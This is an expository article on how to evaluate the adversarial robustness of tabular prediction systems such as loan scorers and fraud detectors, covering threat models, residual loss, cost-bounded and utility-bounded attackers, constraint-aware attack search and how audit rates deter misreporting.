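# Limiting what an attacker can do, by law or technology, as a way to evaluate a prediction system's robustness

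## What an attacker can change, and why robustness depends on it

A prediction system is a model together with the data it reads and the decision it drives. Banks use such systems to approve loans, card networks use them to stop fraudulent payments, and hospitals use them to sort patients by risk. Someone other than the operator usually supplies part of the data, and that person may benefit if the system gets the answer wrong. Any change they make to the data is a perturbation, even if it is large or obvious. Adversarial machine learning studies these changes, and researchers in the field call a system robust when its decisions stay right despite them. Robustness depends on the attacker as well as the model, because the same model can be safe against one person and useless against another who has more freedom to falsify the data.

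*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a lender who scores applicants on income, a credential and declared assets, and lends to anyone whose weighted total reaches a threshold. An applicant who falls short can raise the income figure by earning more or by inflating it. Applicants can earn the credential but cannot forge it. The asset figure is informative about honest applicants but easy to misreport, and declaring more assets does not improve anyone's ability to repay. Earning more or getting the credential is not an attack, because it makes the applicant a better risk.

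Evaluating the robustness of the lender's score requires a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks in much the same way. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The loan applicant needs an approval, whereas a vandal might be content with any error. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker understands the defence completely (the "white-box" setting), because nobody can count on keeping an algorithm secret. A "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

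An attacker's feasible set is every input they could present, given their true case and the limits in force. Suppose an applicant has an income of 30,000, assets of 5,000 and no credential. If nothing stops her from inventing figures, her feasible set contains every application without the credential, at any income and any level of assets. If she can't misstate her income, the set shrinks to those that show an income of 30,000, with any level of assets.

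*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) expresses such limits formally, using four kinds of rule: the attacker cannot alter some features; each feature has upper and lower bounds; each has a type, such as a whole number or one of a list of categories; and some features must be consistent with one another, such as a loan's monthly instalment with its size, term and interest rate. An invented salary can satisfy the last three. Whether the first rule covers income depends on arrangements outside the dataset.

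### Residual loss

Write $x$ for an applicant's true record, $y$ for the correct decision, $f$ for the model, $L$ for the loss from a decision and $F(x)$ for the feasible set. The residual loss is

$$R(F)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in F(x)}L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

For each applicant, the evaluator finds the input in the feasible set that would hurt the lender most, then averages those worst losses over the population. The formula is essentially from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gives each data point a set of allowed perturbations that "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". The paper uses the formula mainly to train better models, while an evaluator applies it to a model that stays fixed. A low value guarantees that average losses stay low under any attack in the set, but not under attacks outside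 it.

The formula allows the set to have any shape. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, define adversarial risk as the probability that a case's set contains at least one point where the predictor is wrong. They choose the set to suit the problem, and suggest trying several to see how a design performs against attacks of different strengths and types. For support vector regression and some related methods, they can bound this risk from above and below using only the training data.

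If a limit shrinks the set of inputs available to the attacker from $B(x)$ to a subset $A(x)$ for every applicant, the largest loss over $A(x)$ cannot exceed the largest loss over $B(x)$, because every input in $A(x)$ is also in $B(x)$. Averaging over applicants preserves the inequality, so $R(A)\le R(B)$ for any fixed model. The difference $R(B)-R(A)$ is the amount by which the limit reduces the average worst-case loss.

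That difference can be zero. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 applicants would default, that the score wrongly accepts 20 of them when everyone tells the truth, and that a large enough figure for either income or assets gets anyone accepted. If only bad loans count as losses and applicants can fake both figures, the residual loss is 300 bad loans. Preventing them from faking just one figure leaves the loss at 300, because they can still inflate the other. Preventing them from faking either reduces it to 20. A lender who tested the limits one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither limit helps.

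The inequality holds only if nothing but the set changes. If the lender reweights the score once income becomes trustworthy, the comparison mixes the effect of the limit with the effect of the new model. Residual loss is an upper bound on the actual loss, because real applicants pursue their own advantage, which need not be the lender's worst case. Blocking a fraudster's favourite trick may push him towards one that costs the lender more. The actual loss can then rise, but the upper bound cannot, because it already accounted for the costlier trick.

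### When a measured score breaks the rule

The maximum in the formula is usually intractable to compute exactly. Evaluators therefore run a search program and report the worst attack it finds, so the reported loss may be too low and the reported robustness too high. The most telling symptom is that a system appears more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call "hardness inversion" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found, for instance, papers that reported better results against white-box attackers than against black-box ones. A stronger attacker can use every attack available to a weaker one, so the true loss over the larger set of attacks must be at least as high. If the measured loss is lower, the search over the larger set missed a worse attack.

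The evaluator can easily fix part of this problem by reusing the attacks found under the tight limit when testing under the loose one, and taking the worse result. The system then can't appear more robust under the loose limit than under the tight one, though both figures may still overstate its robustness.

The value of a limit is also hard to measure, because rules that confine an attacker make it harder to search for successful attacks, and a weak search can make the rules look protective when they are not. Simonetto and colleagues give an example from credit scoring. One of their neural networks had an accuracy of 68.3% before any attack, and an older search that took account of the rules between features left it at exactly 68.3%. An improved search, confined to the same rules and the same maximum distance, reduced it to 0.2%. The older search shortened its steps on a fixed schedule and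 did not check between steps whether the record was still valid, so it could get stuck among impossible records. The newer one adapts its steps to its progress and repairs the record as it goes. On a dataset of botnet traffic with 360 rules, however, the improved search did not lower the accuracy of any of the five models. The rules there may really prevent such attacks, but a failed search alone cannot show that they do.

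*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, lists warning signs that the search for attacks was incomplete. Two of the signs are that allowing larger distortions does not make more attacks succeed, and that an attacker with no distance limit still sometimes fails. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the size of the allowed change, up to the point where every attack succeeds. These checks can expose a bad evaluation, but passing them does not prove that an evaluation is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that shows none of the listed signs but that a better attack still defeats. According to Gilmer and colleagues, by 2018 later work had shown 18 published defences to be weaker than first reported.

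### How much freedom attackers have

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit, and they ask for at least one believable scenario for each kind of freedom.

| Freedom | What binds the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Starts from a randomly drawn input; no human may be able to detect the change | No convincing case; one proposal is a number plate subtly altered to fool a traffic camera |
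| Content-preserving perturbation | Starts from a randomly drawn input; may change anything that leaves the content intact | A pirate who crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | May submit anything that looks or sounds real to a person | An innocent-sounding voicemail that makes a voice assistant unlock a house |
| Content-constrained input | May submit anything that carries the required content or function | Spam that still has to advertise; malware that still has to run |
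| Unconstrained input | May submit anything | A thief who unlocks a stolen phone through its face recognition |

The shrinking-set argument ranks only some of these. An indistinguishable change also preserves content, and every other kind of attacker has fewer options than the unconstrained one. But the argument can't rank changes that preserve content against inputs that look ordinary, because neither set contains the other. A boxing match shown inside a thick border keeps its content but looks odd, and an ordinary email may carry no advertisement.

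The number plate example shows why the top row is empty. A driver might well want the plate to look normal to the police, but making the camera misread it may only bring it to a human's attention, because people can review the photographs. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph is simpler and would defeat a human reader too. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which the attacker had to be undetectable and found none, though stealth would often help.

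The research they were criticising nevertheless used rules closest to that top row. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random input and may move it only a small distance, for example by changing each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. Distance is a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a whole picture by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change for most pictures. More importantly, attackers can often choose their starting input and change it as much as they like. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated this with a model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken under its own small-distance rules. Changing only the background of the image, while leaving the digit clear, defeated it every time. Drawing a randomly oriented line across the image defeated it after a median of six tries and required no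 knowledge of the model. An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the system errs, and a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes this easier.

Experience with deployed systems supports this. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on full access to machine learning products with millions of users. They found that most of the attackers who mattered could not make tiny changes to the model's input but were free to make larger ones.

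Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-distance test matches real threats badly, but hold that a system which fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise call it a necessary but not sufficient condition, and add that even this problem remains largely unsolved. The shrinking-set argument shows that failure in the small set implies failure in the real set only if the real set contains the small one. That holds for someone who uploads image files directly, but may not hold for the loan applicant. A tiny step in the score's arithmetic might correspond to half a credential, or to a change in a figure she cannot alter, so a model could fail the test on inputs that nobody can present.

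This difficulty is greater for records than for pictures. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that read tables of data, finds distance limits less effective for such data because even a minimal change can break the logical or business rules that an expert expects the data to follow. In response, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present a testing tool in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that gives less weight to attacks that change a record by more than a plausible distance. They compute that distance from the number of categorical features and the typical size of the numerical ones. This is a sensible way to guard against absurd records, but the threshold doesn't depend on whether the lender phones employers.

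### Three ways to limit an attacker

A defender can narrow the attacker's options by making a change impossible, making it require more resources, or making it riskier. An impossible change drops out of the feasible set, however much the attacker is willing to spend on it. Computer security usually aims to raise the "work factor", the resources an attack consumes. Evtimov and colleagues give the example of a vision system. A person who can send it image files can replace the whole picture, while a person who has to place a deceptive object in front of its camera needs equipment or detailed knowledge of the model. The attack is still possible, but it may no longer be worth the trouble.

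Raising the risk, by contrast, leaves a false figure as easy to produce as before and increases only the chance or the consequence of getting caught. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore treat risk separately from cost. In their model, one population can fake while another with the same costs and scoring rule improves, only because the two face different checks and penalties. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* makes the same distinction for crime, listing steering column locks under increasing the effort and neighbourhood watch under increasing the risks.

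A limit removes a change from the feasible set only if it makes the change impossible. To account for limits that merely raise the price or risk of a change, an evaluator has to consider only the inputs whose gain to the attacker exceeds their price and risk. This narrower set also shrinks as price or risk rises, so the inequality still applies. But the result now depends on an estimate of what attackers stand to gain and how much they mind getting caught, and that estimate will be wrong for a saboteur with nothing to lose.

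Third-party verification, law and technology can all impose such limits, and a single measure can work in more than one way. Checking every applicant's income against a reliable record makes a false figure nearly impossible, while checking one applicant in ten makes it risky. The lender can estimate the effect of either policy before paying for it by holding the score fixed and calculating the residual loss with and without the check.

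## Measuring an attack by what it costs

Limiting an attacker by distance assumes that people will not notice a small enough change, which makes little sense for records. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) describes a hypothetical fraud detector that reads only the amount of a transaction and the type of device that sent it. It hardly matters whether a person would notice a change from 200 dollars to 201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, because a fraudster who can get 2,000 dollars past the detector has no reason to keep the change small.

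"Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness" proposes limiting the attacker by attack cost instead, meaning the money or effort it takes to make a change. For a real dataset of card payments, the paper estimates that an attacker can disguise the type of device with software for about 10 cents and register an email address with another provider for about 20 cents. Changing the type of card means buying another card, which costs about 20 dollars on darknet markets. Models usually store a category as a row of zeros with a single one in it, so changing any of these three features moves the record by the same distance, even though changing the card type costs 200 times as much as disguising the device.

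A distance is also the same in both directions and at every point on a scale, and a cost need not be. Some borrowers raise their credit score by "piggybacking", which means paying someone with a good score to share a credit account. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs 10,000 dollars and moves the score halfway to its maximum of 1. Going from a score of $s$ to a score of $s'$ then costs, in dollars,

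$$10{,}000\times\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-s'}.$$

Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first increase is five times as large.

According to Kireev and colleagues, early work on attacks against machine learning used costs, but researchers largely dropped them after discovering adversarial examples in image classifiers. Distance limits remain common even in finance. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which tests models for peer-to-peer lending, acknowledges that its attacks do not fully reflect what borrowers can feasibly change, what motivates them or what lenders verify. It calls for attacks whose changes must fit within a budget.

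### A fixed budget or a minimum profit

Write $c(x,x')$ for the cost of turning the true record $x$ into $x'$. A cost-bounded attacker has an attack budget $\varepsilon$ and can present any feasible record that costs no more than that. For each case, the attacker solves

$$\max_{x'\in F(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq y]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,x')\le\varepsilon,$$

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the model's decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The attack succeeds if even one affordable record fools the model. The budget shrinks the feasible set to the records that the attacker can pay for, so averaging the result over all cases gives the residual loss for that budget, with each wrong decision counting as a loss of 1. In their experiments, Kireev and colleagues add up the costs of the individual features, so an attacker who changes more of them spends more.

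A cost-bounded attacker would spend as much on a trivial fraud as on a large one. A utility-bounded attacker compares the cost with the gain $g(x')$, which is what a successful attack brings in. The difference between them is the attack's utility, and the attacker goes ahead only if it reaches some margin $\tau$:

$$\max_{x'\in F(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq y]\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x')-c(x,x')\ge\tau.$$

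If changing the record does not change the gain, the condition becomes $c(x,x')\le g(x)-\tau$. Each case then has its own budget, which increases with the gain.

Suppose a fraudster has two transactions, one worth 200 dollars and one worth 2,000, and the cheapest disguise that gets either past the detector costs 300 dollars. With a margin of zero, he will spend up to 200 dollars on the first and up to 2,000 on the second. He gives up on the first, which would lose him 100 dollars, and makes 1,700 on the second. No fixed budget per transaction reproduces this behaviour, because he could disguise neither transaction with 250 dollars and both with 350. If he wants a profit of at least 500 dollars, his budget for the larger transaction falls to 1,500, and the smaller one is not worth attacking even with a free disguise.

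The fraudster might also turn the first transaction into the second by raising the amount. Kireev and colleagues tested this on the card payments, charging the attacker a dollar for every dollar added, and found that it barely changed the profits from attacking undefended models. This is unsurprising, since the extra cost cancels the extra gain. A thief spending from someone else's account pays nothing for the additional 1,800 dollars, so the result probably understates how much he gains from being able to raise the amount. The formula can handle this case, and it can also count the risk of getting caught as an expected loss.

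### Why a low estimate is safe and a high one is not

Attackers know roughly what their methods cost, but defenders have to guess. Kireev and colleagues argue that defenders need only a lower bound on those costs, because a system that withstands attackers who face the estimated costs also withstands attackers whose actual costs are higher.

The shrinking-set argument proves them right. Let $\hat c$ be the defender's estimate, and suppose that it never exceeds the true cost $c$ of any change. Every record that the attacker can really afford is then one that the defender assumed to be affordable:

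$$\{x'\in F(x):c(x,x')\le\varepsilon\}\subseteq\{x'\in F(x):\hat c(x,x')\le\varepsilon\}.$$

If the assumed set of attacks contains the true set, the residual loss over the true set cannot exceed the residual loss over the assumed set. This also holds for a utility-bounded attacker whose costs are underestimated, because lower cost estimates can only make more attacks look profitable.

A lower bound on an attacker's costs is useful only if it is reasonably close to the true value. Zero is always a valid lower bound, but it makes every feasible change free, so it doesn't show the defender how much protection the costs provide. A very cautious estimate can make a usable system look hopeless, or lead its operator to adopt a defence that sacrifices too much accuracy.

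If the cost estimate is too high, the guarantee no longer holds, because the attacker can afford records that the defender never tested. The measured loss may then be far too low. For the card payments, the attack succeeded in 45% of cases with a budget of 10 dollars and in 57% with a budget of 30, which is enough for all three changes, averaged over three models. If a card really costs 9 dollars instead of 20, an attacker with 10 dollars can make all three changes for 9.30 and should succeed about 57% of the time, while the defender still expects 45%.

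The error can be much worse. Overestimating every cost a hundredfold makes the same records seem out of reach as underestimating the attacker's budget a hundredfold. When Kireev and colleagues trained a defence for a budget of 10 and the attacker had 1,000, the attacker made a high profit.

Adding up the prices of the features can overstate the cost of an attack even if every price is right, because one purchase may change several features or the attacker may be able to reuse it. The price list for home loans puts a forged diploma at 1,000 dollars, but a forger might use the same template for dozens of applications. The list also prices each extra dollar of income at one dollar, a figure that Kireev and colleagues chose partly to show that their method can handle numerical features. That price may be reasonable for an applicant who has to show real money in an account, but if the lender believes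 whatever income people declare, the true cost is close to zero and the estimate is not a lower bound. Researchers can estimate such costs from people's behaviour instead of guessing, as a field experiment in Kenya did.

A lower bound on costs is not enough by itself, because the defender also needs an upper bound on the attacker's budget or gain. Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it depends on all these estimates. The gain is hardest to bound when it comes from outside the transaction. For example, a competitor who wants to discredit a lender might be willing to lose money on every false application.

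### What attackers earned in experiments

Kireev and colleagues ran their attack on more than 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots, about 600,000 card payments, and 300,000 home loan applications. The models were logistic regression, an ensemble of decision trees, and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. The attack starts from the true record and changes one feature at a time, choosing whichever change moves the model's score furthest per dollar. The attacker only needs to submit records and see their scores. Against TabNet, the attacks found on the card payments cost on average only 3% more than the cheapest possible ones, although across all the models a few cost over a hundred times more than necessary.

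The average successful attack on the card payments earned between about 10 and 125 dollars, depending on the model. TabNet was the most profitable target, and the attacker could get almost any transaction past it. For home loans, the average profit was between 400,000 and 600,000 dollars, assuming the attacker keeps the entire loan.

The Twitter accounts show most clearly why the choice of attacker matters. An attacker who could spend 1,000 dollars on each account succeeded in 80% of cases, but one who could spend no more than the account was worth succeeded in 22%. Kireev and colleagues set an account's worth by its number of followers, in effect valuing each follower at a dollar, so a different price would give a different rate. Still, a test with a generous fixed budget would have counted many attacks that lose money.

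The first defence tested was the simplest, blanking out every feature that the attacker can change. A model that ignores those features is immune to the attacks under study. On the Twitter data this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a more complicated defence wasn't worth trying. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the card payments, and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the home loans, where random guessing gets about 50%. The home loan model was then too inaccurate to be much use to a lender, so the question for the loans was whether a defence could keep the informative features and still resist manipulation.

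The defence they tested was adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked records. A cost-bounded version gives the simulated attacker the same budget in every case, while a utility-bounded version gives a larger budget where the gain is larger, which concentrates protection on the cases worth most to an attacker. Each worked against the attacker it was designed for. With cost-bounded training, for instance, attackers had to spend more than the assumed budget before they made a substantial profit.

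Cost-bounded training worked less well when the defender assumed the wrong kind of attacker. On the card payments, it still helped against attackers who picked the profitable cases, but at a budget of $30 it reduced accuracy so much that blanking out the features worked better. On the home loans, it barely helped, and attackers made even more profit against one model trained with a budget of $4,000 than against the undefended model.

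For that last result, Kireev and colleagues measured the average profit per successful attack. This average can rise even if attackers take less in total, because a defence may stop the petty attacks and leave the lucrative ones. Such a defence would still not reassure a lender much, since it mainly prevents the smallest losses.

Utility-bounded training did better. At the same accuracy, it consistently left profit-seeking attackers with less profit, and it also gave some protection against attackers with a fixed budget. On the home loans, a lenient version that defended only against attackers who would clear at least a million dollars reduced the success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend utility-bounded training to defenders who do not know what the attacker wants. Its advantage was less clear when attackers could increase their gain by raising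 the transaction amount. It still beat no defence, but stricter versions no longer worked reliably better than lenient ones.

### Why discarding impossible attacks misleads

A record that the attacker can afford must also be possible. Kireev and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing features that they could treat as independent, but loan records and network traffic contain many fields that depend on one another. Many evaluators ignore these dependencies during the attack and deal with the impossible records afterwards.

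In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) tested seven standard attacks on systems that detect network intrusions. Up to 80.3% of the records the attacks produced were invalid, for example because they combined a protocol with a service that does not run on it. After the researchers discarded the invalid records, severity, their measure of harm, fell by 52.49% to 99.84% for most attacks. They also tested attacks built against one model on other models. In that test, the severity of one standard attack on a random forest, a type of decision-tree model, fell from 48.03 to 4.27.

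Grini and colleagues rightly conclude that counting impossible attacks exaggerates the danger and can misdirect defence spending. They also conclude that the rules make the models more robust, but this does not follow. The attacks were not designed to obey the rules, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about whether an attacker who tries to obey them would succeed.

The loan applicant in the earlier example cannot misstate her income but can invent assets. A search without this limit might raise her income to 80,000, find that the scoring system now approves her, and stop. The evaluator then discards the record as impossible and counts the case as safe. But the system would also have approved her with her true income and 90,000 in invented assets, a record the search missed because it stopped at its first success.

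In symbols, let $\hat x$ be the record that the search finds when it ignores the rules, and let $A(x)$ be the set of records that are really possible. If losses are never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}[\hat x\in A(x)]\,L\big(f(\hat x),y\big)\Big]\le R(A).$$

The left side is the loss from the attacks that remain after filtering. Each of these attacks is genuine, so it is a lower bound on the residual loss. The true loss may be far higher, so a defender who wants assurance needs an upper bound.

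Even the lower bound holds only if the evaluator divides the number of successful attacks by all the records, including those the filter removed. In one test by Grini and colleagues, severity rose from 35.39 to 44.13 after filtering. Discarding records cannot create successful attacks, so the figure was presumably a rate among the remaining records. Such a rate rises when the filter removes a larger share of the failed attacks than of the successful ones, and falls in the opposite case.

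### Searching within the limits

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the order of these steps matters. They attacked one neural network on Lending Club loan records with a fixed maximum distance, and varied only how they handled the rules. When the search ignored the rule that ties a loan's monthly instalment to its other terms, and they filtered out invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 valid records per run changed the model's decision. When the search recalculated the instalment after every step, the average was 2,071.0.

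They then also froze the fields that a borrower cannot edit, such as credit-bureau records, and the number rose again, to 2,832.3. The search with more freedom had missed attacks that were available to it, which is the hardness inversion that Gilmer and colleagues warned about. About a quarter of the decisions that the freer search changed involved records that still broke some rule, whereas every record was valid when the fields were frozen.

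Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that penalizes each broken rule and increases the penalty for as long as the rule stays broken. The paper compares this attack with a standard one that ignores the rules, counting only valid records as successes. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) tests a standard attack on a phishing detector with and without a step that repairs invalid records.

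| Data and source | What the figures count | Attack ignores the rules | Attack takes account of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Zeng and colleagues | Valid records that change the decision | 3.7 | 2,071.0 |
| Loans, Nishad and colleagues | Share of attacks that succeed with a valid record | 0.0% | 45.2% |
| Network traffic, Nishad and colleagues | Same | 2.2% | 83.8% |
| Medical devices, Nishad and colleagues | Same | 12.6% | 97.8% |
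| Water distribution, Nishad and colleagues | Same | 1.0% | 25.6% |
| Phishing pages, Ben-Tov and colleagues | Same | 3.3% | 67.1% |

Zeng and colleagues make the cleanest comparison, since Nishad and colleagues changed the whole search method as well as how it treats the rules. Their attacker also knows everything about the model and may alter any sensor reading, and for the water system the only rule was one they had inferred from the data. But the gaps are large and all in the same direction. Nishad and colleagues also looked for a single change that would work when added to any record. It succeeded on 58.3% of new network traffic records and 75.4% of new medical device records, but only 2.9% of new loan records.

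An attack's success also depends on how long the attacker keeps searching. On the botnet data with 360 rules, an improved search had failed against all five models. Simonetto and colleagues then added a slower method that breeds candidate records and keeps the best, and one model's accuracy fell from 96.1% to zero and another's from 95.1% to 40.8%. With ten times as many rounds, three of the five models failed completely, while the other two still resisted the attack. Letting the attacker move further from the original record made little difference. For the three models that failed, the rules had slowed the search without removing the successful attacks.

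Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid record as a correct decision, as a filter does, so a model scores higher when the attacker is incompetent. On a dataset of web addresses, one model kept its accuracy of 93.6% against an older attack that ignores the rules, but its accuracy fell to 8.9% against their combined attack.

### When the rules do protect, and whether they are right

Some limits can stop most attacks. On a dataset of online payments, Zeng and colleagues found an average of 93.7 valid successes when the attacker could edit every field, and 4.3 when the fields outside a fraudster's control were frozen. They attribute the difference to the fields each model relies on. Much of the useful information about payments is in fields the attacker cannot change, while the loan model relies on fields that borrowers supply themselves.

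The figure of 4.3 still depends on a distance limit, which Zeng and colleagues describe as a stress test and not a model of what attacks cost. No encoded value could change by more than 0.1, and switching categories takes a change of 1, so by their own formulas the attacker could never change the type of card. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, that change cost 20 dollars. The distance limit might therefore rule out attacks that a real fraudster could easily afford.

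Ben-Tov and colleagues had a program infer the rules for valid records from the training data, so that no one had to write them by hand. Their attack changes as few features as it can, and a solver then adjusts the new record to satisfy any rules it breaks. The attack succeeded against a phishing detector 87.6% of the time. Earlier researchers, whose attacks under the same kind of rules succeeded at most 60% of the time, had concluded that inferred rules protect a model well.

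A record can satisfy all the inferred rules and still be impossible. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on records from a bank's marketing campaign by breaking rules they knew to be true. The older kind of inferred rules caught only 7.9% of the broken records. A newer kind caught 75.1%, but wrongly rejected 11.7% of genuine ones. Missing rules make a system look more vulnerable than it is, and false rules make it look safer than it is. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) does not use CaFA because CaFA's rule-finding step cannot handle datasets with too many constraints.

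Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages and tried to make the changes their attack recommended by hand. Six of the pages (about 55%) got past the detector while looking the same to a visitor. The sample is tiny, but these attacks were working web pages, not just altered feature values. Adding the inferred rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible, because the program that inferred them had missed some subtler relationships between features.

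### Reporting a score that an operator can use

A misleading score can affect which model an operator buys. On the online payments data, Zeng and colleagues compared a neural network, a set of decision trees and a combination of models. Against an attack that ignored the rules, the neural network came first and the trees last. After filtering, the trees came first and the neural network last. A bank can't learn from either ranking which model would do best against an attacker who works within the rules.

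Discounting implausible records instead of discarding them leads to the same problem. Silva and colleagues tried their testing tool, which scores robustness from 0 to 100, on a network-intrusion model. The model scored 83 (73 in the worst case) against attacks that ignored the structure of the data, and 65 (13 in the worst case) against attacks adapted to it. One attack had changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, but the discount reduced that figure to 0.12%. When the researchers repaired the attack's records instead, it changed 42.9%. They warn that testing with unsuitable attacks could make a model seem robust when it isn't.

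The low score of 13 may still be too high, since most of the adapted attacks repaired their records only at the end. Silva and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules at every step, as Zeng and colleagues do. The evaluator should also report the share of all cases in which a valid attack succeeded, alongside the model's accuracy under attack. Zeng and colleagues used the stricter test to compare defences on the loan records. Adversarial training raised the neural network's score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316. The undefended network had scored 0.308 before any attack. Clipping extreme values to a normal range, a simpler precaution, had no effect.

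These benchmarks enforce the rules without pricing the changes, while Kireev and colleagues price the changes but treat the features as independent. An evaluator who combines the two by pricing each field and adding up the prices may count the cost of one decision twice. For example, when an applicant asks for a smaller loan, her monthly instalment also falls at no further expense. If both changes were priced, the total would no longer be a lower bound on the cost of the attack. It is safer to price each action a person takes, such as forging a payslip or buying a card, and then use the rules to determine which fields change.

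## How the chance of being checked changes an attacker's choice

Checking can change a profit-seeking attacker's choice even if it misses most lies, because he has to consider what he would lose if caught.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti model this with the lender described earlier, who scores applicants on income, a credential and declared assets. Besides the scoring rule, the lender sets a penalty and, for each fakeable feature, a detection probability, the chance that a false value gets caught. In most models of people gaming a score, the lender controls only the scoring rule, so it can respond to an easily faked feature only by giving it less weight or dropping it. Applicants know the penalty and the detection probabilities before they apply. Those who fall short of the threshold can improve honestly, fake something or give up.

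The stakes, written $\Delta$, are the difference in utility between winning approval and getting caught. In the paper's example, approval is worth 1, rejection 0 and getting caught −1, so the stakes are 2. An applicant caught faking loses the loan and also incurs a penalty of equal value.

Let $k_j$ be the cost of faking feature $j$ by enough to reach the threshold, and $p_j$ the detection probability for that feature. Once the applicant allows for the risk, faking the feature costs her

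$$k_j+p_j\Delta.$$

She compares this with $h$, the cost of her cheapest honest route to approval. If $h$ is more than the value of approval, $u$, she would sooner give up than take that route, so a fake only has to beat the smaller of the two. The gaming rent is what faking saves her before any risk:

$$D_j=\min(h,u)-k_j.$$

Faking feature $j$ stops being worthwhile when its cost plus its risk is at least $\min(h,u)$, which rearranges to the deterrence condition

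$$p_j\Delta\ge D_j.$$

### The lender's example

The applicant is one point short of the threshold. Her best honest option is to earn the credential, which costs 0.6, since raising her income would cost 0.8. Faking the income figure costs 0.3 and faking the asset figure costs 0.2.

| | Earn the credential | Fake income | Fake assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before any risk | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cost at 5% detection | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
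| Cost at 40% detection | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Gaming rent | – | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Lowest rate that deters | – | 15% | 20% |

At 5% detection the attacker fakes her assets, and at 40% she earns the credential. The lowest detection rate that deters her from faking is the rent divided by the stakes, which is 0.3 / 2 = 15% for income and 0.4 / 2 = 20% for assets. At exactly those rates she is indifferent and, by assumption, behaves honestly. The asset figure needs more checking because it is easier to fake.

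The lender has to reach both rates at once. If it checks income at 15% but leaves assets at 5%, she will fake assets instead, which still costs her only 0.3. Raising only one rate would look useless, as blocking one of two fakeable figures did in the earlier calculation of residual loss.

These rates also assume that she has an honest option within reach. An applicant who could never earn the credential or a higher income can only fake or give up, so his rents from faking are 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for income and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for assets. Detection rates of 35% on income and 40% on assets would deter him, but he would give up rather than improve. If a fraudster applies under a throwaway identity and loses only the loan when caught, his stakes are 1, and the lender has to catch 70% of false incomes and 80% of false asset figures. If faking were also free, only certain detection would deter him.

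An evaluator who wants to include this in the residual loss can therefore leave out false records only for applicants whom the checks deter. With both rates at 20%, the checks deter people who could earn the credential for 0.6, but not people without an honest route, who will still fake it and will succeed four times in five.

The rents depend partly on the scoring rule. Suppose that the lender doubles the weight on assets and the applicant is still one point short. She now needs to invent only half as much, so faking costs 0.1, the rent rises to 0.5 and deterring her requires a 25% chance of detection. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, when costs are proportional to the amount faked or improved, the scoring rule affects the choice of checks only through its effect on the rents. The lender can therefore work out the rents under each candidate rule, find the best checks for those rents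 and compare the results. Checking may make it worth keeping a useful feature that the lender would otherwise have discarded, but the gain from checking can never exceed the value of the information in the fakeable features.

Subsidizing real improvement can also lower the audit rates needed to deter misreporting. In *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Chen and colleagues studied audits that steer people from misreporting towards real improvement, and found that it can be worth spending part of the audit budget on a subsidy for improvement. In the lender's example, a subsidy that cut the cost of the credential from 0.6 to 0.45 would reduce the required audit rates from 15% to 7.5% for income and from 20% to 12.5% for assets.

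### Why some faking remains

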